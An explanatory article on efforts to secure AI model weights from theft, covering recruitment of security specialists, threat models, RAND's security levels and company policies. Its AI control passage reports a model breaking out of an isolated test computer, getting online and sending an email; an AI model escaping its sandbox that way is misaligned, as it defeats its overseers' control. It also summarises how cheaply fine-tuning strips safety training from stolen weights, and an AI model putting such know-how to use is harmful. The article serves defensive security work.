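# Longtermist work on protecting AI model weights from theft

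## Who took up the problem, and whom they recruited

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes weights as massive matrices stored mostly in data centres with high-performance AI chips, though some copies are still on researchers' laptops. RAND, an American policy research organisation, calls them an AI company's "crown jewels" in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because the company's spending on data, algorithms and computing all goes into producing them.

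Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Theft of weights is a problem for closed models, and preventing it is part of information security, the work of protecting information and computer systems from unauthorised access, copying, alteration or destruction.

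The people who took up information security for AI as a cause came largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most with given resources. Effective altruists choose problems by importance, tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglectedness (how few people and resources are already devoted to the problem). Many are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Since 2019, some of them have argued that companies building advanced AI must be able to protect their models from theft, and have tried to recruit people who could do the work.

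### Open Philanthropy's search for an expert

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving, began looking for a full-time information security expert. The expert would judge which security measures would deter attackers, help grantees put them in place, and build up a field of specialists concerned with global catastrophic risks. More than a year later, Open Philanthropy had still not filled the position. Two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser, explained why in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), which they wrote in a personal capacity.

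Senior professionals had told Open Philanthropy's staff that it was a "seller's market", in which good candidates could choose between jobs with large teams, interesting systems and pay of six or seven figures. Open Philanthropy was offering a role with little prestige in the profession and no familiar title. Its staff knew too few people in the field to judge applicants well, and they were wary of giving a stranger access to sensitive information and a list of their grantees' weak points. They also worried that grantees would feel obliged to work with whomever their funder hired. Many of these problems were specific to Open Philanthropy's position as a funder and would not affect a technology company filling a normal job.

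In a post, Zabel and Muehlhauser proposed that people who already cared about catastrophic risk should learn security. Such people would mind the unusual job description less, and they might think harder about resisting governments' hackers. Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended the path mainly to people with a technical background. Their best guess was that these people should train on a top industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps at an intelligence agency such as the American NSA or the British GCHQ, though they acknowledged that they had not looked into this much. They expected the training to be very hard, and advised people to switch only if they could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. One reader replied that the post had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

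They also guessed that work on catastrophic risks could at that time use about 3 to 15 security experts, mostly for AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, by 2029. They considered demand above 75 at least "plausible" if projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

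In 2020, effective altruists did not yet count AI security as part of AI safety, according to *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*. Its writer, who teaches a course called AI Security Fundamentals, started in the field that year.

Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim took the problem further. Ladish was then a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, and Heim worked on AI hardware and policy at the research group GovAI. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) argued that keeping state hackers out of AI companies could lower the risk of human extinction. Ladish left Anthropic that year and went on to run Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities and demonstrates them to policymakers. Heim became known for work on governing AI through the supply of computing power, and RAND's *Securing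 AI Model Weights* thanks him, among others, for help with editing, review and strategy.

### The advice of 80,000 Hours

Most of the recruiting has run through 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. Zabel and Muehlhauser had already discussed their reasoning with its staff in 2019. In April 2023 it moved information security into its top tier of careers. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gave three reasons. Reckless people could steal AI or biotechnology from even the most careful developers. Staff at AI companies had said that security roles were very important and hard to fill. The career was also low-risk for the person choosing it, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of information security analysts to grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. That growth is a little at odds with the claim that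 the work was neglected, but 80,000 Hours thought the shortage was of people willing to work for a handful of unusual employers.

The decision drew on a career review by Bloomfield, to which Ladish contributed. The review was written for beginners, who could study computing at university, or start at an IT help desk without a degree and move into security from there. Bloomfield advised spending the first few years defending a technology or financial company that already did security well, because small organisations with important missions had little capacity to train anyone. Bloomfield also warned of "security theatre", where an employer wants security mainly to satisfy regulators, and the specialist slowly realises that the work protects very little.

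*AI security*, the 2026 rewrite by 80,000 Hours, is addressed mainly to people who already have professional security experience. 80,000 Hours reasons that they can learn what they need to know about AI much faster than an AI specialist can learn to think like an attacker, and advises them to start applying for jobs at once. For newcomers, the route has narrowed to getting good quickly at one subfield, such as a single method of hardware verification, or winning a place on a research fellowship. The 2019 plan was to turn people worried about catastrophe into security engineers. By 2026 the focus had shifted mostly to recruiting those already working in security, in large part because 80,000 Hours does not think there is time to train specialists from scratch.

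It names shortages in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and of people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine learning. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving gives a similar list in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, online by February 2026. Chaver asks for mid-career engineers from AI companies, the largest cloud providers or national security, as well as people who can write technical standards and people who can found organisations.

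People have disagreed for some time about how much the recruits' motives matter. In a comment on Bloomfield's review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why an AI safety organisation could not simply hire ordinary professionals and explain its particular concerns to them. The reply gave two cases from experience. In the first, a company with altruistic goals had explained its motives clearly to contractors, but they still wrote its security policy around winning customers, and even told staff not to be the reason for a lost sale. In the second, the security chief of a large technology company was asked how AI start-ups should guard against leaks that could harm the world, and suggested that they buy cyber insurance. The reader found this helpful but concluded that if experts miss the point, a small consultancy could brief them, and relatively few altruists would need to learn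 security. The anecdotes support that conclusion at least as well as they support mass retraining. 80,000 Hours has since moved some way towards the reader's view. It now lists a focus on catastrophic risks among the things that "help", well below security experience, though it still wants many more people.

The field has also become wider. In 2019 and 2023 the threat was an outsider who steals something, and dangerous biological research needed protection alongside AI. In the 2026 advice biology survives mainly as something an attacker might do with a model. Two other tasks now stand beside protection from outside attackers:

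- AI control means preventing harm from a model that may itself pursue goals its developers did not intend. Such a model resembles a disloyal employee, except that it may have wider access than any one person and act faster than people can step in. 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which during training broke out of an isolated test computer, got online and sent an email.
- Verification means checking that companies and governments keep to rules or treaties on AI. It calls for tracking advanced chips and proving what a data centre has been computing, with methods that hold up even when a government is trying to cheat.

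These problems can reasonably be grouped together because they call for the same skills. 80,000 Hours notes, for example, that early researchers on AI control overlooked useful ideas from sandboxing, an established technique for running untrusted programs in isolation. But grouping them makes it harder to tell whether the original problem, theft, still has too few people working on it.

### How neglected is it?

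Ladish (2024) recalled in a February talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that Anthropic's security team in 2022 had consisted of Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time. By the time of the talk, it had grown to "a few dozen people" and was due to double soon. Its leader, Jason Clinton, had joined from Google in April 2023 as Anthropic's first chief information security officer, according to a conference biography, Databricks' *Jason Clinton*.

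Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic's whole staff grew from 85 to 300 in one year, apparently 2023. Security grew much faster than the rest of the company, from two part-timers in a staff that began 2023 at 85 to a few dozen people, roughly a tenth of the 300. Not all of them worked on protecting weights, since Clinton was also responsible for office IT, physical security and regulatory compliance. The Stack later reported that Vitaly Gudanets, formerly of Netflix, had taken over as security chief with Clinton as deputy, and that the company was recruiting for incident response and cloud security, among other roles.

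Chaver tried to count everyone in the field by listing organisations and estimating how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects. This gave about 120 people who had significantly advanced work on five problems that bear on existential risk, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time workers. The table breaks this down and includes two better-staffed areas for comparison. Its first two rows, theft and sabotage, together make up one of the five problems.

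| Problem | People contributing, by Chaver's estimate |
|---|---|
| Protecting weights and algorithms from theft | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from sabotage during development | 30–50 |
| Controlling who may use models and computing power | 2–10 |
| Verifying what data centres compute | 20–30 |
| Using untrusted AI workers safely | 5–15 |
| Preventing and handling rogue deployments of AI | 1–5 |
| *For comparison:* securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 |
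| *For comparison:* securing AI-written code | 120–150 |

Chaver calls the investigation "relatively shallow" and expects to have missed independent and unpublished work. The estimate for theft cannot include everyone who defends an AI company day to day, because Anthropic alone had about that many security staff two years earlier. It is better read as a count of people developing new defences. On that reading, theft is no longer the most neglected problem in the field, since far fewer people work on rogue deployments and on controlling who may use models.

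The 2019 forecasts have held up well. Demand for more than 25 experts has almost certainly arrived, with three years to spare. Whether demand has passed 75 depends on what is counted. Chaver's figure of 120 contributors is above 75 and the estimate of 40 to 60 full-time equivalents is below it, but both count people at work, while Zabel and Muehlhauser were forecasting demand, which includes unfilled jobs. If even part of the companies' own security teams is included, the higher forecast looks right too. Zabel and Muehlhauser did not foresee how much of the demand would come from AI control.

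The people who call the field neglected are also recruiting for it and know each other, so their estimates are not independent. Chaver works for a funder that is looking for applicants, and 80,000 Hours thanks Chaver in its 2026 review and sends would-be founders to that funder's incubator. Still, both say where help is less needed. Chaver does not recommend red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their flaws), tests of models' hacking skill or the defence of critical infrastructure as top priorities, because these already have money and attention. 80,000 Hours likewise sets aside jobs that amount to conventional cybersecurity with AI tools. It still calls work on the worst cases neglected, and finds very few commercial firms that tackle AI control or defence against state attackers.

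Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Coefficient Giving has allocated more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014, according to the University of Waterloo, one of its grantees. Its AI staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers to find projects worth funding. 80,000 Hours also lists Longview Philanthropy and the British research agency ARIA as funders of AI security. Pay was one of the obstacles in 2019, but 80,000 Hours says even nonprofits and small companies can now match what other security jobs offer.

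Founders are harder to find. Coefficient Giving is trying to produce some through its *Navigators Incubator*, whose first cohort focuses on AI security. Participants receive roughly their current salary, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they develop a plan, ideally for an organisation that could grow to $10 million or more. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a briefing for the incubator, names only a few groups already working on theft: RAND; the SL5 Task Force, which is turning RAND's highest security level into a usable standard; the Intelligence Security Lab, which is developing highly secure computing clusters; and the AI companies' own teams, which want better security without slower development.

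80,000 Hours warns recruits that AI changes so fast that their work may soon be out of date, and that what they build may not get much use. It says many employers are small and have hardly anyone with practical security experience, so a new recruit may get little supervision or useful feedback and will have to set their own direction.

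## How a theft could lead to catastrophe

The call for recruits rests on Ladish and Heim's 2022 argument that stealing an AI model could help bring about human extinction or some other permanent disaster. In their account, governments come to see advanced AI as strategically important and have their hackers target the companies building it. These companies are hard to defend because so many people and machines take part in making a model. When a theft succeeds, powerful AI reaches people who are less careful with it than its developer was. The prospect of theft also adds to the pressure on everyone to hurry.

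### Why states would steal, and whether they can

Ladish and Heim expected states to target AI companies partly for military uses and partly for money, since these companies had by then raised $216.6 billion. They worried most that states would come to see artificial general intelligence as a strategic prize in itself, much as they once saw nuclear weapons. Military planners can read the same books that convinced effective altruists of AI's importance. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war has the same reason to steal it whether or not it is right.

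In 2022 this was largely a forecast. Ladish and Heim pointed out that the US, China, Russia and Israel were acting as if AI would improve their drones, submarine detection and hacking tools, but they granted that spies might overlook companies working on something that seemed far off. It is harder to believe now that spies would overlook them. In July 2026 Forkast reported that China's commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreigners' access to model weights. A government considering such restrictions presumably also sees some value in foreign companies' weights.

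Attackers have many possible ways into an AI company. The paper on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the company's models. OpenAI also needed cloud servers, systems for collecting data and an interface for customers, much of which ran on other people's software. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has over 20 million lines of code, and a flaw in any of them might let someone in. A malicious browser plugin might also give an attacker access, as might a help-desk worker who resets a password for the wrong caller.

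Ladish and Heim supported this with examples of past thefts, as Ladish did later in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$, possibly made up mostly of teenagers, broke into Nvidia, the chip designer that much of the AI industry depends on. The group took source code, information about graphics cards, and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. It got in by tricking people, without needing any undiscovered software flaws. Professional hackers working for a state would presumably be more capable.

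China's theft of designs for the F-35 fighter shows the weakness of a long supply chain. According to Ladish, the US had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, so it had strong reason to guard the designs. But many companies worked on the aircraft, and the hackers broke into the less secure ones and used them to reach the others.

Chinese hackers also took 22 million personnel records from the US government, including the forms on which applicants for security clearance list their debts, past relationships and foreign contacts. These forms help identify people who might be vulnerable to blackmail, which matters to any company that relies on trusted staff. The theft also exposed CIA officers, even though the CIA kept its files elsewhere, because a supposed diplomat who should have had a clearance but was missing from the stolen records was probably a spy. The US had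 to pull agents out of several countries.

People arguing for more security chose these examples because the defences failed. The examples show that a state can steal things that another state badly wants to keep, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed. There have probably been more successful thefts than the known cases. Ladish notes that most targets on leaked NSA lists had never been identified as victims. A company that has noticed no break-in cannot easily tell whether its defences worked, nobody tried, or it missed the theft. Ladish said in 2024 that states had probably already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies, but he gave no example.

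Weights have leaked by simpler means. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model in 2023, and within a couple of weeks someone had put them online for anyone to download. Ladish recalled the leak in a 2024 podcast interview with Filan, *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*.

### Misuse by the thief

Weights are more useful to a thief than most secrets because a stolen model works straight away. Ladish told Filan that China could learn a lot from the plans for the F-35 fighter but could not build the jet from them alone, because that takes know-how the plans do not contain.

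A stolen model also loses much of what made it safe. A developer can screen what users ask and what the model answers, and can ban users who break the rules. When a thief runs the model on their own computers, the main obstacle left is safety fine-tuning, a late stage of training in which the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen, Ladish and colleagues (2023) tested how well safety training holds up once others have a model's weights. They used Llama 2-Chat 13B, whose weights Meta had published after a safety effort involving more than 350 people and months of trying to break the model. They trained it a little further to comply with harmful instructions. The original model refused 99% of 520 such instructions, while the altered one refused 2%, and none when it had three tries at each. The altered model scored slightly lower than the original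 on most tests of general ability. The retraining cost less than $200, compared with about $553,000 in computing to train the original.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same to a model five times as large, using a single graphics processor. Where part of the model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, LoRA keeps *W* fixed and adds a correction, so that the output becomes *Wx + BAx*. Training changes only *B* and *A*, which together hold far fewer numbers than *W*. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the altered one refused 5, with no loss on two tests of general ability.

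According to Ladish, a model learns a lot of harmful material from the internet, and safety fine-tuning trains it to withhold that material without removing it. Training on a few examples is then enough to make the model share it again. Ladish admits to not really understanding the mechanism, or why refusal is so much harder to train than to undo.

Those experiments are now three years old, and the attack soon became cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports stripping the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Defences have improved less. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that developers of tamper-resistant training often report that it survives thousands of hostile examples, but even the best methods fail after several hundred steps of retraining when other researchers attack them. Leaving dangerous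 material out of the training data is a more durable defence, at least for whole fields of science, and some models filtered this way have resisted thousands of steps. But that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although suitable data could be harder to find. A model without any knowledge of biological threats can also answer questions about them if the user supplies a textbook. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

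The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain to work and in many cases can damage the model. However, Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* says that removing the safety training from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes a few hundred dollars and basic expertise. A state that stole a leading model would have the resources to experiment with ways of removing its refusals.

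Good evidence supports the claim that a thief can strip a model's safeguards, but how much harm would follow depends on what the model can do. Lermen and colleagues conceded that the models of their day posed limited risks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that researchers trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

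More recent models can do more. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on a joint British and American government test of a later Moonshot model. The testers gave it a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models, with some safeguards switched off for the test, completed 28.5. That gap is roughly what a hacker would have gained at the time by stealing one of the American models instead of downloading Kimi K3. In ordinary use, the American models' refusals keep much of this ability out of reach. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit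 SaferAI could not finish a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently.

A catastrophe also requires someone who wants it or is reckless enough to risk it. Ladish told Filan that the world has been lucky that few capable people want to kill on a large scale. AI might multiply the number of capable people by ten, which could matter a great deal, but that figure is a guess. Ransomware is easier to predict because criminals already have the motive. The governments best able to steal a leading model have little reason to start a pandemic. Misuse would probably threaten human survival only if the stolen model leaked again to someone more malicious or reckless, or became a weapon in a war that escalated out of control.

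### Losing the time to be careful

Ladish worries more about what thieves might build next. In the interview, Ladish imagined a company that has very powerful models and holds off making them stronger until it has learned to control them. That could take a long time, and the company can wait only while nobody else is close behind. A thief who takes the source code as well as the weights can train a stronger model without waiting. Ladish therefore thinks source code is probably more dangerous to lose than weights. The code is also harder to protect, because the files are tiny by comparison and many more employees need to use them.

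Ladish adds that anyone willing to steal a model is less likely to follow its developer's safety plans. The thief is by definition behind, and safeguards often make a system slower or less capable, so removing them is a quick way to catch up. This sounds right for a desperate company, but the inference is weaker for governments. Intelligence agencies steal routinely, so a theft is little evidence of how carefully their country would handle AI. Any developer that is behind would feel the same pressure to catch up, but theft makes carelessness more dangerous by giving the thief a powerful model.

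Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave security a more modest role in 2023. Instead of a plan, Karnofsky proposed a "playbook" of four measures, each of which would improve the odds even if the others failed. The measures were security, research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), standards and monitoring, and AI companies that are both successful and careful. Security would mainly give developers time. If a government needed months to steal a model, the model's developer could use those months to put the first roughly human-level AI systems to work on alignment and on demonstrating the dangers to others. Karnofsky could describe a success in each of the other three measures that would put the world in a good position almost by itself, but the only such success for security was a "somewhat far-fetched" computing environment secure enough to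 hold hostile AI systems more capable than people.

Karnofsky also thought that thieves would often need more than the weights to get the full benefit of a model, because they would have to reproduce the surrounding software and working methods. Ladish's comparison with the F-35 suggests the opposite. Both can be right, since getting a stolen model's help with a cyberattack requires much less supporting software and expertise than using it to overtake the company that built it. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, which is relevant to his argument for keeping careful companies ahead.

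Fear of theft could do damage before any theft takes place. Ladish and Heim say only that better security would reduce competitive pressure, but a likely reason is that a company gains little by slowing down if it expects to lose its lead to hackers. No experiment supports this argument in the way that BadLlama supports the one about misuse. It rests on judgement about how companies and governments would behave when the stakes are unprecedented.

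### Could better security make things worse?

Securing the weights might encourage a race. A government has more to gain from winning, and more to fear from losing, if the loser can't soon steal the winner's model. Ladish and Heim expect the opposite effect, and both could occur at different times. Security could raise the stakes while the race is still open, and later let whoever is ahead give up some of the lead to be more careful. Companies already compete hard for customers and investors, so higher stakes would probably change little for them. They could matter more to a government that had been counting on theft to keep up. Nobody has measured either effect. The risk of encouraging a race seems a good reason to doubt that security will calm one between states, but a weaker reason to leave the weights exposed.

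Spying can also be useful. A reader of Ladish and Heim's post pointed out that a government is less tempted to cut corners if its spies report that its rivals are far behind, and that espionage can serve as a rough check on whether others are keeping to a treaty. The reader still expected better security to do more good than harm. A report that a rival is about to catch up would make a government more tempted to cut corners. Spies can often find out how far a rival has got without taking the model, so protecting the weights need not end the reassurance they provide, though hiding all signs of progress could. Governments could also protect their weights and still let inspectors verify what their data centres are doing, if the methods for that can be made to work.

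In the 2024 talk, Ladish concedes that government power is dangerous but thinks companies will not keep out the most capable states without heavy government involvement. Governments have the best attackers to test the defences, can vet staff more thoroughly than employers are allowed to, and can post armed guards. Ladish also sees a strong argument for centralising the work, because fewer projects mean fewer targets. A commenter on Ladish and Heim likewise doubted that a company could hold off a state without another state's help, and added that even the CIA and NSA have failed to catch every mole.

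But a government that guards the most powerful AI may end up controlling it. Ladish is "quite worried" about a government monopoly and points to many documented cases of extreme government abuse. For longtermists this is a serious drawback, since a regime with sole control of such a technology might be very hard to remove. Ladish proposes a partnership in which companies keep a large role and new institutions hold the government to account, but admits to having no clear plan for one and says, in effect, that there is no better option. The case for this partnership depends on the claim that weights must be safe from the best state hackers. If a delay of some months is enough, as in Karnofsky's argument, companies might manage it with much less government involvement.

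## Whether the strongest attackers can be kept out, and at what cost

How much protection a company needs depends on whom it wants to keep out. AI companies and governments had no common scale for discussing this until 2024, when RAND supplied one. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security, then sorted attackers into five classes and described a level of security to match each.

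### RAND's five levels

The researchers first listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to planting flaws in a supplier's software, reading secrets from a machine's electrical emissions and seizing the building with soldiers. RAND found that real attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. The experts then scored how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. Each security level includes defences against the methods its class of attacker could plausibly use. Probably only states could use eight of the methods, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have thought about them.

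In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the leader of the research gave rough figures for the five classes. The table lists them alongside a few of RAND's measures. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one attack | Some of what the level adds |
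|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Dozens of people, up to $1 million | Access to weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of defence |
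| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

The top levels need so many layers because states collect zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. Two or three layers work well against a hacker with one or two zero-days, but Nevo thinks a state could have 50 or 100. China requires any researcher or company with a presence in the country to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. Intelligence agencies may also know methods of attack that nobody else has thought of. In the mid-1970s, for example, IBM discovered a way to break most existing ciphers and discussed it with the NSA, but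 outside researchers did not find it until the late 1980s.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Its experts agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo argues for a small number. If a company gives 50 employees full access and is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This result depends heavily on the 2% doubt, which is a guess, and on the assumption that each employee decides independently. With a doubt of 0.1% per person, the chance of a leak would be about 5%, but few companies could claim to be that sure of 50 people. A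 company can avoid the problem by letting staff use the weights without being able to copy them.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are practical to protect. Weights are far too large to memorize, unlike a model's design, which many engineers need to know. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights directly, since customers and most researchers only need the model's answers, which a company can send through a narrow, closely monitored channel.

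*Illustration.* Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes. The weights then come to 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes. The time needed to send them out depends on the speed of the connection:

- At 1 gigabyte a second, 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.
- At 100 kilobytes a second, 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 20 million seconds, or about 231 days.

A slow connection gives defenders months to notice a theft, but they could still miss it. The hackers behind the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, were inside their victims' networks for about 14 months before anyone caught them. A thief could also settle for a less precise copy, which at half a byte per parameter would take about 58 days to transfer. Limiting the connection speed also doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

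RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. At about six bytes a word, a limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows about 17,000 words a second, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers but far too little for a service that millions of people use at once.

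### The SL5 Task Force

Several of RAND's measures for SL5 did not yet exist in usable form. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is working out how companies could put them in place. Its technical side includes about 100 people, among them security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues set out a first draft of the standard in March 2026, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

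They assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that their government has built up over decades. The defender they mainly have in mind is a company whose AI can almost do AI research by itself. They expect such a company to get more value from using its best model for research than from selling access to it.

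The design depends on that expectation, because its main measure is a network with no outside connections. A model on such a network cannot serve customers over the internet, so a company that also wants to sell the model needs a second copy somewhere less secure, and a thief will target that copy. RAND noticed the same gap in 2024 and called for more research on serving customers at SL5.

Inside the isolated network, the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only software the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights in even if every other defence fails, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted disks. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals. The company sorts employees into five tiers.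 For the top tiers, it interviews references, monitors work intensively and restricts what employees may do after they leave.

The hardware may take longest. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to decrypt a model only inside the chip, so that an attacker who controls the rest of the computer still cannot read it. This is a form of confidential computing, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly backed in 2024 as the next step for protecting weights. Two years later, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical tampering. New chips take years to develop, so AI companies would have to press their suppliers now.

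The Task Force therefore started with the work that will take longest. It wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government powers, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection between enclaves against a state. If no one can, companies may be unable to train one model across several distant data centres, unless they find a way to do it by, for example, exchanging disks once a day. An attacker might also hide something harmful in the training data, and no existing method reliably catches this. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

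### The argument over feasibility

Some of RAND's experts agreed with the commenter on Ladish and Heim's post who doubted that a company could hold off a state, but the experts' views ranged widely. Some thought SL3 would already stop every attacker, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Nevo says that known breaches rule out the first view, and that the second goes a little too far because states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted. There is little public evidence for judging the views in between. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level operations they knew of had never become public.

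In the 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that AI companies were then between SL2 and SL3, and thought that keeping out the strongest states could take up to five years of research and a third of a company's budget. Five years from 2024 is 2029, the later of the Task Force's two target years. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither date is based on experience building such a system.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues against people who think that companies can't protect AI from the best state hackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage half-jokingly calls them "security doomers" but concedes a lot to them. Brundage agrees that the main drawback of strong security is slower research, and that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company acting alone couldn't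 accept a measure that halved its pace. Brundage also grants that requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers that American AI companies depend on.

Brundage argues that keeping most algorithmic insights secret would cost too much, but that a company could treat the weights of its most important models like the contents of a vault. It would allow only certain kinds of data through the cables and require several people to approve any transfer of weights. Brundage compares this with nuclear weapons, which governments keep both secure and ready for use, and with the private keys that underpin internet security. Owners routinely keep these keys safe, even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

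These comparisons show that very good security is possible for some valuable things, but they are less convincing about the cost. A cryptographic key can sit in one small device, whereas a large model has to run on many chips and its owner keeps changing it. Brundage also wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it, which becomes harder as models get more expensive. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about $1 billion, and Brundage expected training runs to pass that figure soon, at which point even a theft costing $1 billion could be cheaper than training the model.

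Brundage's strongest practical suggestion is that governments and philanthropists pay for confidential computing and secure software that every company could use, so that no company has to slow down alone to invent them. Others seem to agree. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security needs most. Confidential computing came fourth, partnerships between government and companies sixth, and a tamper-proof device for holding weights eighth. A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, which suggests that the leaders did not want to rely on defences alone. Three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, a security company that would benefit from some of this work, and they disclose this.

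### What the companies have promised

AI companies describe their security plans in published safety policies, which set out the protections a model should have if it has particular dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, examined three of these plans as they stood in 2025 and found that they stopped at SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful AI. Anthropic said it would eventually keep out states, but Stein-Perlman saw no credible plan to do this. This raises Ladish's worry that a developer cannot take the time to be careful if thieves are close behind. Stein-Perlman thought SL5 would take a couple of years to prepare and would slow down any company that adopted it alone, so companies would have to act together. Until they did, he thought they should at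 least say what security they would want if they had no competitors.

Anthropic has since done something close to this. The first version of its policy included a promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends roughly SL4 for any developer whose AI could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. For its own models, Anthropic promises research and monitoring instead of a particular level. It will fund "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and will log all important development work so that AI can search the records for threats. It had started two of the moonshot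 projects by April, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

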